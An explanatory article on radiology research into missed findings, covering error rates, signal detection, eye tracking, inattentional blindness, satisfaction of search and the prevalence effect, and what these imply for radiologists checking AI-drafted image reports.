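# What radiology's research on missed findings teaches about human checking of multimodal AI outputs

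## What is a perceptual miss, and what does checking an AI's account of an image involve?

Radiologists are physicians who interpret medical images, such as X-rays and CT scans, and write a report for the doctor treating the patient. Now and then a report leaves out a tumour or a fracture that is plain on the image once somebody points to it. This is a perceptual miss if the radiologist did not see the finding or did not register it as abnormal. Since the 1940s, researchers have measured how often this happens. Their results now also matter to people who check what AI models write about images, because an AI's account can leave things out too.

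For example, a man with a cough might have a chest X-ray. A vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text about them, would draft the report, and a radiologist would have to approve it. Companies are developing such products. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, describes one that would cover more than 100 findings. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces another, still investigational, whose drafts a radiologist reviews, edits and approves.

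Suppose the draft says in three sentences that the heart is enlarged, that there is a little fluid at the bottom of the right lung, and that there is no pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the chest and can collapse the lung). The image also shows a nodule, a round spot about a centimetre across, half hidden behind the left collarbone, but the draft does not mention it.

### Three checks on one draft

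Before approving the draft, the radiologist has to check each statement in it against the image. The sentence about the fluid gives both the place to look, the bottom of the right lung, and the thing to look for. If the fluid is not there, the statement is unsupported, which AI researchers often call a hallucination.

A statement can be right that a finding is present but describe it wrongly, for example by giving the wrong side or amount of fluid. *RadCoT*, a framework for detecting errors in radiology reports, has categories for errors like these, such as a measurement given in metres instead of millimetres, or a conclusion that suggests only observation for a large lung mass. Checking the description takes more judgement than checking whether the finding is present, but the radiologist is still looking at a place named in the draft.

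Nothing in the draft leads the radiologist to the nodule it omits. To find out whether the draft has left anything out, the radiologist must search the lungs, ribs, heart and margins of the film for any abnormality. Even if all ten sentences in the draft are correct, this is the same full search they would have made without it.

Software can get round this, in a way that makes plain where the labour lies. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a checking program that receives, along with the report, a score for how strongly the image supports each of a list of abnormalities. If the report affirms an abnormality with a score of 0.2 or lower, the program should flag a contradiction. If the score is 0.6 or higher and the report mentions the abnormality only in uncertain language, the error is hedging, and if the report does not affirm it, the error is an omission.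 The program can find omissions by running down the list because the searching took place before the list existed. A human checker has no list. (And an abnormality that never made the list escapes the program as well.)

Checking statements overlaps somewhat with searching for omissions. To verify "No pneumothorax," the radiologist has to follow the edges of both lungs. If the draft had also said that the lungs were otherwise clear, the radiologist would have had to search all of both lungs to verify that, and would have found the nodule.

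Omissions were the most common fault in at least one recent set of AI-generated reports. For *CPVB-RG* (2026), three radiologists judged 135 chest X-ray reports that a model had generated. They rated 60.7% completely correct and found only minor omissions in another 28.9%. About 6% contained wrong statements or important omissions alongside correct findings, and 4.4% were entirely wrong. The sample was chosen to cover a wide range of findings, so these rates don't represent routine practice. One radiologist assessed each report first and the other two reviewed that assessment, which is weaker evidence than three independent assessments.

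Reviewers working independently tend to disagree about what a report omits. In *RadRef* (2026), two radiologists independently marked false findings and omissions in 200 reports. Their judgements of omissions had a correlation of only 0.386, where 1 means they ranked the reports identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

The little evidence available does not clearly show that people catch fewer omissions than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a planted-error study in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. However, comparing two documents differs from searching an image, and similar catch rates can also mean that the reviewers were bad at catching both kinds of mistake.

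### Misses and misreadings

If the radiologist approves the draft without noticing the nodule, the AI's omission becomes the radiologist's perceptual miss. If they notice the nodule but take it for a harmless old scar, they have made an interpretive error, which much of the literature calls a cognitive error. *256 Shades of gray* (Bruno, 2017) describes a miss that no gap in knowledge can explain. A skilled and experienced subspecialist twice missed a swallowed coin in the oesophagus on a chest X-ray.

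Brady's *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) attributes 60 to 80% of radiologists' errors to perception and the rest to interpretation, and Bruno gives the same range for perception. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) divides diagnosis into four steps: detecting that something is there, recognising it as abnormal, working out what type of lesion it is, and naming the disease. The split between perception and interpretation is less certain than the figures suggest, because a report that omits a finding doesn't show whether the reader never noticed it or considered it and dismissed it. Eye tracking can help separate these cases, but radiologists don't use it in routine practice, so researchers usually label every omission perceptual, as Waite and colleagues acknowledge.

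The share of errors that are misses also depends on how they are counted. All three reviews draw on a 2014 classification by Kim and Mansfield, who sorted 1,269 errors from eight years of case conferences at a US Army medical centre. Plain under-reading, where the abnormality was visible and the radiologist did not report it, accounts for 42%. Waite and colleagues point to another 42% that were also missed findings but had a suspected cause, such as an earlier abnormality on the same image or too much trust in a previous report. Misses therefore make up 42% or 84% of the collection, depending on whether the second group is included. Faulty reasoning accounts for 9% either way. Somebody had later noticed all of these errors, so the collection probably over-represents those that are obvious on a second look.

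A finding left out of a report was not necessarily missed. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists reviewed X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and compared what they saw with the original human reports, which left out an enlarged heart in up to 43.8% of cases. Some of the original readers may have seen it and decided it wasn't worth mentioning. Models learn to write reports from collections like this one, which contain such omissions.

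### Why the error rate is both 30% and 4%

Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, set out to compare four kinds of chest film for tuberculosis screening but found that the readers varied too much for a simple comparison. Five specialists read the same 1,256 standard films. One called 50 of them positive, and another called 100 positive. One reader read the set twice and, the first time, missed 22% of the films he called positive the second time.

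L. Henry Garland, a California radiologist, forced the profession to take such results seriously, although a professor of radiology he knew hoped he would drop the subject because it was bad for morale. He began with *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949). His *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures* (1959) reported that experienced radiologists missed about 30% of the chest X-rays that showed disease, called 2% of the normal ones diseased, and disagreed with their own earlier readings 20% of the time.

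Brady cites Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who has published extensively on error, for an average error rate of 30% in retrospective studies and 3 to 5% in daily work. *Pre-procedural disclosure of potential diagnostic errors in radiology*, published in 2026, still quotes both figures.

The two error rates have different denominators, so they do not conflict. Garland gave the example of 100 films, 10 abnormal and 90 normal, from which a reader misses three of the abnormal films and wrongly calls two of the normal ones diseased. That is five mistakes in 100 films, or 5%. But the purpose of reading the films is to find the ten patients with disease, and the reader has missed 30% of them. Similarly, if a hospital department reads 1,000 examinations and one in eight is abnormal, missing 30% of the 125 abnormal ones means about 38 misses, or about 4% of all examinations. Any false alarms on the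 other 875 add to that error rate.

Bruno and two colleagues concluded in *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015) that the prevalence of error does not appear to have changed since researchers first estimated it, and *Neurocognitive Mechanism of Perceptual Errors in Radiologists* (2026) says the same of perceptual errors. This conclusion deserves some caution because the 30% figure is an average over very different tests. Among the studies Brady lists, one found that readers had missed 19% of lung cancers on plain chest X-rays, and another found 40%. Waite and colleagues give a range of 13 to 90% for academic settings, depending on the conditions and on what counts as an error. The people who assemble the test cases also decide how subtle they are, which strongly affects the result.

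Discrepancy rates in everyday practice also depend on what counts as a discrepancy. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants rechecked 993 emergency CT and MRI examinations that trainees had reported overnight. They disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, but only 5.6% had a discrepancy that would alter the patient's management, and 1.8% had a major one.

Most errors probably never come to light. Bruno made two rough estimates of how many errors an average American radiologist makes in a year. The first, based on the share of reported harms that one state attributed to radiology, was about 19. The second, based on a 4% error rate and a normal workload, was about 700. Both estimates rest on crude inputs, but that alone probably doesn't explain so wide a gap. Bruno interprets it to mean that the great majority of errors go unnoticed or do no harm.

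Anyone who measures how well people check AI drafts must also choose a denominator. In the *CPVB-RG* sample, about 90% of the drafts had no serious faults. A radiologist who approved every draft unread would be right about nine times in ten, but would have a catch rate of zero, because the catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the checker finds and corrects.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the decision criterion

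Yerushalmy used two measures that are still standard. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the reader calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader calls normal. Garland's imaginary reader, who missed 3 of 10 abnormal films and called 2 of 90 normal films abnormal, has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of about 98%.

Signal detection theory explains such a pair of numbers with two quantities. Every film gives the reader some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Abnormal films give more of it on average than normal ones, but both kinds vary and the two ranges overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the discriminability, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The decision criterion is how much evidence the reader needs before saying that something is wrong. If both kinds of film vary in the same bell-shaped way,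 then

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity),

where z turns a percentage into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For Garland's reader this gives 0.52 + 2.01, or about 2.5.

If the same reader lowers the criterion to halfway between the two averages and d′ stays the same, sensitivity and specificity are both about 90%. The reader now misses one abnormal film instead of three, but calls nine normal films abnormal instead of two, so total mistakes double from five to ten. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless follow-up scan. To miss only one abnormal film and still overread only two normal ones, the reader would have to get better at telling the films apart, raising d′ to about 3.3.

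The same arithmetic applies to a person checking AI drafts, with "this draft contains an error" in place of "this film is abnormal". Sensitivity is then the share of faulty drafts that the checker flags. A stern warning about AI mistakes might raise sensitivity only by making people more suspicious, in which case they will also flag more drafts that were fine. Higher sensitivity alone therefore doesn't show that people have become better at telling faulty drafts from good ones.

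### Visible in retrospect

Measuring sensitivity requires knowing which films are abnormal, and Yerushalmy had no independent way of knowing. He pooled 20 readings for each person (five readers, four kinds of film) and counted as positive the 62 people with at least 11 positive readings. For 21 of them, all 20 readings were positive. For the other 41, a single reading had on average a 27.6% chance of missing the lesion, although he had used the same readings to decide who counted as positive.

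Surgery or an autopsy can sometimes settle the matter, but usually the standard is other radiologists. Brady describes the accepted definition of an error as a substantial departure from the consensus of one's peers, and prefers the word "discrepancy" for many of the cases that people call errors. The peers are not very steady themselves. When three specialists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read 60 abdominal CT scans, they had major disagreements with a colleague's reading in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%, by Brady's account. (Bruno has the two figures roughly the other way round.)

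Peers also tend to reach their consensus after they know how the patient fared. Harvey and colleagues (1993), in *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast Carcinoma*, measured the effect of this knowledge by reviewing mammograms taken before diagnosis in 73 women with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know that cancer had followed saw evidence of it in 30 of the women, or 41%. Reviewers who had the later mammogram beside them saw it in another 25, bringing the total to 75%. Most of the extra findings were asymmetric densities, patches where one breast looks denser than the other, and the researchers concluded that missing many of these may not have been an error.

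This is partly a change in what people see, as well as in what they are willing to say. In *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, Schill, Gray and Brady (2023; a different Brady) showed 34 radiologists mammograms with varying amounts of visual noise and asked whether each contained a mass or a calcification. On the noisiest versions, readers scored 0.60 if they had already seen the clear image and 0.55 if they had not, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The effect is small, and the radiologists had to tell two types of abnormality apart rather than find one. But the images were shown in shuffled order, so it is hard to attribute the difference to readers repeating an earlier answer.

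In *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception* (2020), Chen, Littlefair and colleagues had 16 radiologists sharpen a blurred chest image until they could find a nodule, then blur it again until the nodule disappeared. The amount of blur differed between the two points, which indicated hindsight bias, and the gap was larger for fainter nodules. The radiologists' experience did not significantly affect it. After a warning about hindsight bias, the gap was no longer significant. This is encouraging, but the warned round always came second, so practice may explain some of the change.

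If the nodule behind the man's collarbone turns out a year later to be cancer, an investigator who knows where it was will see it at once and wonder how anyone could have approved that draft. A blinded test is fairer. Radiologists who do not know what happened review the same image and draft, and the investigator counts how many of them find the nodule.

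## Why do trained readers miss findings that are visible?

If the investigator asked the radiologist who approved the draft whether they had looked behind the man's left collarbone, the answer would be unreliable, because people remember poorly where they have looked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. Their memory of where they had looked was no more accurate than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked.

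An eye tracker shines infrared light on the eye and works out where a reader is looking from the position of the reflection relative to the centre of the pupil (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). The eyes jump to a new spot about four times a second, and researchers call each pause between jumps a fixation. Dwell time is the total length of all the fixations on one area.

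### How eye tracking sorts misses

The recording shows only the centre of gaze, but people also see things a little to the side of it. To decide whether a reader looked at a nodule, researchers have to assume a useful field of view, the area around the centre of gaze within which a person can do a given task without moving their eyes. Somebody reading a newspaper, for example, sees the whole page but can read only a few words at a time. The field is limited because sharpness falls off away from the centre, neighbouring objects interfere with each other, and attention covers only part of what is in sight. It is also larger for a big mass than for a small nodule.

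Harold Kundel of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues measured how close to a faint nodule on a chest X-ray readers need to look to detect it. Readers did best when the nodule was within 3.5 degrees of the centre of gaze, about 4 cm on a film 70 cm away. In another experiment, the group showed X-rays for only 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, and the detection rate fell by half when the nodule lay 5 degrees from where the reader was looking.

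In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used recordings of readers' eye movements to sort missed lung nodules into three types of error. If the reader's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, the miss was a search error. Otherwise, the type depended on the dwell time, or how long the gaze stayed there. A miss with a dwell time under 600 milliseconds was a recognition error, meaning that the reader's eyes had passed over the nodule without the reader picking it out from the ribs and blood vessels around it. A miss with a longer dwell time was a decision error, because the reader had looked long enough to notice something but had not reported it.

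About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so the readers had looked at roughly 70% of the nodules they missed. Wu and Wolfe report similar proportions from various later studies.

These percentages depend on the thresholds the researchers choose. If the radiologist's gaze came no closer than 4 degrees to the nodule behind the collarbone, the miss is a search error under the 2.8-degree rule. But if the researcher assumes that the useful field reaches 5 degrees, the radiologist counts as having looked at the nodule, and the same miss becomes a recognition or decision error. Similarly, if the eyes rested on the nodule for half a second, the miss is a recognition error with a threshold of 600 milliseconds, but a decision error with the 480 milliseconds that Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, gives for the same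 classification.

Researchers disagree on the size of the standard field. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021), a review of 25 eye-tracking studies of lung nodules, gives a radius of 5 degrees for X-rays. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* refers to a customary *diameter* of 5 degrees, which makes the area a quarter as large. It uses 2.5 degrees for its own CT scans because those images are more complex and its readers were novices.

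The safer conclusion is only that readers had usually looked at or near the nodules they missed on X-rays. In one of the studies that Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed, readers had looked at 65% of the missed nodules for more than a second. In another, few of the missed nodules had received no gaze at all.

A long look is harder to interpret. The reader may have suspected a nodule, considered it and decided against it, which would make the miss closer to an interpretive error than a perceptual one. Or the reader may have lingered without knowing why. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, tracked the eyes of six radiologists as they searched 18 chest CTs, half of which contained nodules. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average. Yet their eyes rested on the missed nodules for 228 milliseconds, compared with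 175 milliseconds on the same places in normal scans, and their pupils were slightly wider. Six people without medical training showed no significant difference on either measure.

DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that the radiologists' visual systems detected nodules that the radiologists were not aware of. The dwell times fit that conclusion, although six readers is a small sample. The pupil measurements are weaker evidence. The untrained group's gap in pupil size was about three times as large as the radiologists' and in the opposite direction, yet it was still not significant, so the measure must be very noisy.

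These results suggest that when a person reads an AI's text first, a sentence that names a location in the image will draw their eyes there and prevent search errors at that spot. If the text omits a finding, the person may still look at it and not report it. Software does change where people look. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that, in eye tracking, readers with AI support gave more of their attention to suspicious areas.

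### Most of the lung goes unsearched on CT

A chest X-ray is a single image that a reader can cover in a few dozen fixations. A chest CT is a stack of about 300 cross-sectional images that the radiologist scrolls through. A nodule 5 mm wide takes up about one two-thousandth of the image it appears in.

Geoffrey Rubin and colleagues tracked the eyes of 13 radiologists reading 40 such scans for *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*. They had inserted 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm wide, at random places in the lungs. They counted a piece of lung as searched if it came within about 3 cm of the centre of gaze. By that measure, the radiologists searched an average of 26.7% of the lung in a little over three minutes per scan. Individual readers found between 30% and 73% of the nodules, and those who searched more of the lung tended to find more (correlation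 0.62).

Rubin's 2015 review, *Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening*, reports that the readers found 49% of the nodules on average. They looked near another 26% but did not report them. The remaining 25%, which their gaze never came near, were search errors. These made up about half of the misses, compared with 30% in the 1978 X-ray study.

Some of this difference may come from how the studies defined search errors. Rubin used a distance of three centimetres of lung, which on the study's screens corresponded to a field only 2.6 degrees across. This was much narrower than the field Kundel's group had assumed, and with a narrower field, more misses count as search errors. Rubin's choice has some support, because 990 of 992 detected nodules lay within that distance of the reader's gaze. However, readers usually look straight at something they notice at the edge of vision before marking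 it, so they may have first noticed some of these nodules from farther away. Wu and Wolfe think a real shift towards search errors is plausible, since a CT shows each finding more clearly but gives the reader far more to search. They say the right studies have yet to be done.

Searching a quarter of the lung is also less careless than it sounds. Wu and Wolfe compare it to looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen, where a sensible person does not check the floor. In this experiment, though, knowing where nodules tend to be cannot have helped much, because Rubin's team had placed them at random. The readers still covered 75% of the nodules while searching 27% of the lung, when they would have covered only about 27% if their eyes had moved without regard to the nodules. Most of the nodules probably drew the readers' gaze while still in their peripheral vision, and the readers missed many of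 those that did not.

How much a nodule stands out depends on what surrounds it. Rubin shows two 12 mm nodules. One is alone in clear lung and easy to see, while the other lies among blood vessels 5 to 8 mm wide and is much less conspicuous. The same happens with real cancers. An international screening consortium reviewed the previous year's scans of 104 patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer. In 54% of the patients, the cancer had been visible but nobody had identified it, and in another 23% the radiologist had seen it but not classed it as malignant. Of the 56 visible cancers that nobody had identified, 21 were about the same size as the vessels around them.

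Most 5 mm nodules are harmless, so radiologists can miss half of them without missing half of the cancers. In repeat rounds of two large screening trials, radiologists' sensitivity for cancer was about 95%.

Radiologists also differ in how they go through a stack of CT images. Trafton Drew and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 radiologists and found two approaches. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through its depth, and "scanners" looked over each section before moving on. Drillers found 60% of the nodules and scanners found 48%. The method may not fully explain this difference, because Van De Luecht and Reed report that the drillers also read more than twice as many chest CTs a week.

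Someone who examines a CT after reading the AI's text will probably leave most of the lung unexamined, and will find a nodule the AI omitted mainly if it is conspicuous enough to notice in peripheral vision.

### A first impression without a location

Radiologists sometimes say that an image looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Kundel and Nodine tested this in 1975 by showing radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for their eyes to move. The radiologists still classified about 70% of the images correctly, compared with nearly all of them when they had unlimited time.

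Karla Evans and colleagues later found the same ability with mammograms. After viewing a mammogram for half a second, radiologists could tell whether it was abnormal with a d′ of about 1. But when they then had to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast, they did no better than chance, even on the images they had felt most sure about.

*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) investigated what the radiologists were picking up. To test whether it was a difference between the left and right breasts, the researchers paired breasts from two different women, which destroyed the natural symmetry. Performance got worse but stayed above chance. When shown one breast at a time, the radiologists could still pick out women with cancer, even from the healthy breast, where there was no tumour to see. Ratings of breast density,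 a known risk factor, did not explain the result. Removing fine detail from the images hurt performance much more than removing coarse shapes, so the signal seems to lie in the fine texture of the tissue.

In the last experiment, the radiologists saw only small patches, each about an eighth of a breast. They achieved a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40 on tumour-free patches from women with cancer. If eight patches carried independent evidence, combining them would multiply d′ by the square root of eight, giving roughly 0.9 to 1.1, which is about what radiologists achieved with whole breasts. A weak signal spread through all the tissue would therefore be enough to explain why radiologists can sense that something is wrong but can't say where.

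A d′ of 1 is far too low for diagnosis. It gives a sensitivity and a specificity of about 69% each when the decision criterion is halfway between the two averages. Evans and colleagues put the prevalence of cancer in screening at about 0.3%. Among 1,000 women, a reader relying on the impression alone would therefore pick out two of the three with cancer and about 309 of the 997 without it. This estimate does not account for people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare.

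A radiologist's first impression of an image may add something to a full reading. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, 19 breast radiologists rated 60 cases twice, once after seeing the images for half a second and once under normal conditions. The ratings from the brief viewing contained evidence of malignancy that the detailed readings did not capture.

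When the image stays on the screen, what readers see in the first moments also guides where they look. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* cites a study in which radiologists looked at two-thirds of the cancers within a second of a mammogram appearing. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2016), a review of eye-tracking research, found that novices typically took one and a half to two times as long as experts to reach an abnormality. This is consistent with readers failing to point at the tumour after a flash, because the flash experiments used subtle abnormalities and removed the image before readers could look more closely.

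A radiologist who has just read that a mammogram shows nothing suspicious may still feel that it looks wrong. They are likely to set that feeling aside, because the text is definite and the feeling isn't tied to any particular part of the image they could check.

### Missing what one is not looking for

Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five chest CTs. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan, 48 times the size of an average nodule and spread over five sections of the stack. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attention is on another task. Psychologists had shown the effect years earlier with a film of people passing basketballs. About half of the viewers, who were counting the passes, failed to see a person in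 a gorilla suit walk through the game.

On average, the radiologists spent nearly six seconds on the five sections of the scan with the gorilla, and their eyes rested on the gorilla itself for 329 milliseconds. Most of these misses were recognition errors in Kundel's scheme. Wu and Wolfe explain that a reader searching for small, round, white spots uses those features to direct attention, and the gorilla had none of them.

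The gorilla experiment used an object that does not occur in lungs, so its result may not apply to medicine. Lauren Williams, Drew and colleagues therefore repeated it with real abnormalities, as Orenstein describes in *The Gorilla in the Room*. Fifty radiologists searched chest CTs for lung nodules. The final scan also showed abnormal lymph nodes and a large breast mass that might have been cancer. Two-thirds of the radiologists missed the mass, and one-third missed the lymph nodes. When the researchers asked radiologists in a second experiment to report a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph nodes.

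This result is especially useful for anyone who has to check an AI's text, because it came from changing the instruction. The mass was not hard to see, since 97% of readers could find it. According to Williams, the readers who missed it had searched at least as thoroughly as the others, so telling them to be more careful with the same narrow task would probably not have helped.

Trainees and senior radiologists in Williams's study were about equally likely to miss the mass. Van De Luecht and Reed conclude from other studies that experts are less susceptible to inattentional blindness, so whether experience helps is unsettled. But Williams's study is the one that used abnormalities a radiologist might see in practice.

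Radiologists make the same kind of miss in ordinary practice. Taylor describes an X-ray of a two-week-old premature baby, taken to confirm that a feeding tube had reached the stomach. The tube was in place, but the radiologist missed a healing fracture of the upper arm near the edge of the picture. In another case, a 15-year-old had an X-ray of the whole spine to monitor a curvature, and the radiologist missed a large pneumothorax.

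Knowing what to look for can also help a great deal. Taylor cites an experiment in which about 60% of radiologists did not notice that researchers had removed a collarbone from a chest X-ray. When the X-ray was requested as part of a search for spreading cancer, which often affects bone, 83% noticed. In another study, a relevant clinical history raised experienced radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays from 38% to 84%, and trainees' from 16% to 72%. A wrong or distracting history can lower accuracy by leading radiologists to search in the wrong place.

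Readers can miss a finding even when they know that other things may turn up. Wu and Wolfe describe a laboratory task in which non-radiologists looked for three specific pictures and, at the same time, for anything in three broad categories, such as animals or hats. They found the specific pictures easily but missed over 30% of the items from the categories, although they knew to look for them. In radiology, "Is there a little fluid at the bottom of the right lung?" is like searching for a specific picture, while "Is there anything else wrong?" is like searching for a category.

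The man's draft report lists an enlarged heart, some fluid and no pneumothorax. A radiologist who reads it first should be more likely to miss the nodule than one told only to report everything abnormal.

### Missing the second finding

Finding one abnormality makes a reader less likely to report another, an effect called satisfaction of search. Taylor gives the example of a seven-year-old boy who hurt his elbow in a fall. The radiologist found two subtle fractures on the X-rays, of the kind that readers often overlook, but missed that one of the bones was out of its joint. Kim and Mansfield attributed 22% of the errors in their collection to satisfaction of search.

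The size of the effect is easy to overstate. Taylor cites a study of bone X-rays with several findings each, in which readers detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third ones. Readers presumably find the most obvious abnormality first, so the later ones may have been harder to detect. A fairer measure is how often readers detect the same abnormality with and without another one present. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues tested this in 1990 by adding artificial nodules to chest X-rays, and readers detected fewer of the original abnormalities when the nodules were present.

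The name "satisfaction of search" comes from the first explanation, that readers feel satisfied once they have found something and stop looking. Later experiments found evidence against it. In Berbaum and Krupinski's *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, readers again saw chest X-rays with and without added nodules. They spent as long on the images with nodules as on those without, so they had not stopped early. When nodules were added, they were just as good at telling whether other abnormalities were present, but more reluctant to report them.

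In signal detection terms, d′ stayed the same and the decision criterion rose. A reader who has already reported a nodule needs more evidence before reporting a second finding. Berbaum and Krupinski reexamined the early studies and found the same change in criterion, which nobody had noticed, but accuracy had also fallen in those studies. They conclude that the effect has changed over the years for unclear reasons, possibly because training and practice have changed.

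Eye tracking has not settled what goes wrong, because the answer differs from one study to the next:

| Task, as described by Wu and Wolfe | How the readers missed the second finding |
|---|---|
| Work by Kundel, Nodine and colleagues | Mostly recognition errors, with only brief looks at the missed finding |
| Abdominal X-rays (Berbaum's group) | Search errors in some types of examination, many recognition errors in others |
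| Chest X-rays (Berbaum's group) | Very few search errors, 35% recognition errors, 58% decision errors |
| Faint letter Ts among Ls, with untrained people | 37.8% search errors, 24.3% attributed to an overloaded memory, about 20% recognition and decision errors together |

The chest X-ray results fit a raised criterion and not the idea that readers stop looking, because most of the readers had looked at the second finding for some time before leaving it out. Stopping early might explain the search errors in the other tasks, but those errors could also occur when readers search for the usual length of time and spend too much of it in the wrong places.

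Matthew Cain and colleagues, who ran the experiment with letters, propose that keeping the first target in mind uses up working memory needed to find the next one. They point out that people kept looking back at targets they had already found, as if to refresh their memory. Brunyé and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had tested this explanation on physicians reading medical images. Bruno told Orenstein that he favours another explanation, in which the first finding captures attention so completely that a reader can look straight at the second without registering it.

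Wu and Wolfe conclude that these misses have no single mechanism, which seems right given how much the tasks differ. A single remedy is therefore unlikely. Telling readers to keep searching would help those who leave part of the image unexamined, but not those who see the second finding and think it too doubtful to mention.

If a finding supplied by an AI affects a radiologist the same way as one they found themselves, a draft that correctly reports the man's fluid will make the radiologist less likely to add the nodule, perhaps even after noticing it. The effect may differ, though, because readers in the experiments above had to find the first abnormality themselves, and confirming someone else's finding may take less effort and memory.

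### Repeating an earlier report

Radiologists often have a patient's previous report when they read a new examination. If that report left out a nodule or called it a scar, the next radiologist may repeat the mistake. Radiologists call this an alliterative error, or "satisfaction of report".

Kim and Mansfield put 6% of the errors they collected, about 76 cases, in this group. People at the case conferences judged in retrospect why each error had happened. They could not watch the original radiologist read the old report, and the record would be the same whether the radiologist had trusted a colleague or overlooked the nodule independently, so the count could be too high. It could also be too low, because people have less reason to look again and find the mistake when two reports agree.

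The 6% figure also doesn't measure how often a reader who sees a wrong report goes along with it. Most examinations cannot produce an alliterative error, because they have either no previous report or one without a serious mistake. To measure the risk, researchers would have to knowingly give some readers wrong reports, give other readers the same images without the reports, and compare how many in each group miss the finding.

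The inattentional blindness experiments suggest that a reader may repeat an earlier report's miss because they look for the things that report mentions. The reader may also raise their criterion, requiring more confidence to report a nodule when a colleague has apparently looked at the same lung and found nothing. On an eye tracker, the first explanation would show the reader's eyes passing quickly over the nodule or never reaching it, while the second would show them staying on it for a long time.

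Unlike an old report, an AI's draft describes the image now on the screen. A radiologist who sees a nodule that last year's report doesn't mention can suppose that it has appeared since, but if the draft doesn't mention it, either the radiologist or the AI is wrong. If radiologists repeat a draft's mistakes as they repeat those in earlier reports (alliterative error), those who read this draft before looking at the X-ray will leave out the nodule more often than those who have seen no draft. The approved report will then look as if two readers had agreed that there was no nodule.

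## Do people miss more when errors are rare?

Most of the AI drafts that a radiologist checks will be right, and a better AI will produce fewer wrong ones. People miss a larger share of the targets they search for when those targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking people to search displays for a target and varying how often it was present. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. In searches of this kind, people can look at each display for as long as they like, so the targets don't disappear before people can find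 them. Other researchers have since found the effect with driving hazards, X-rays of baggage, mammograms and skin lesions, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports.

### The same cancers in the clinic and in the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work by adding 100 mammograms with fictitious names to an urban hospital's screening service over nine months. Fifty showed a cancer that was visible at least in retrospect, and the other fifty came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The researchers added the cases slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, who learned it was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. Nine months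 after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They called 20% of the normal cases abnormal in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

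The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Nobody's treatment depended on the answers in the laboratory, so radiologists risked little by calling a doubtful case abnormal. On the other hand, as Evans and colleagues argue, they should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) also found that radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory. The 30% rests on 50 single readings, so the true rate could be between about 17% and 43%.

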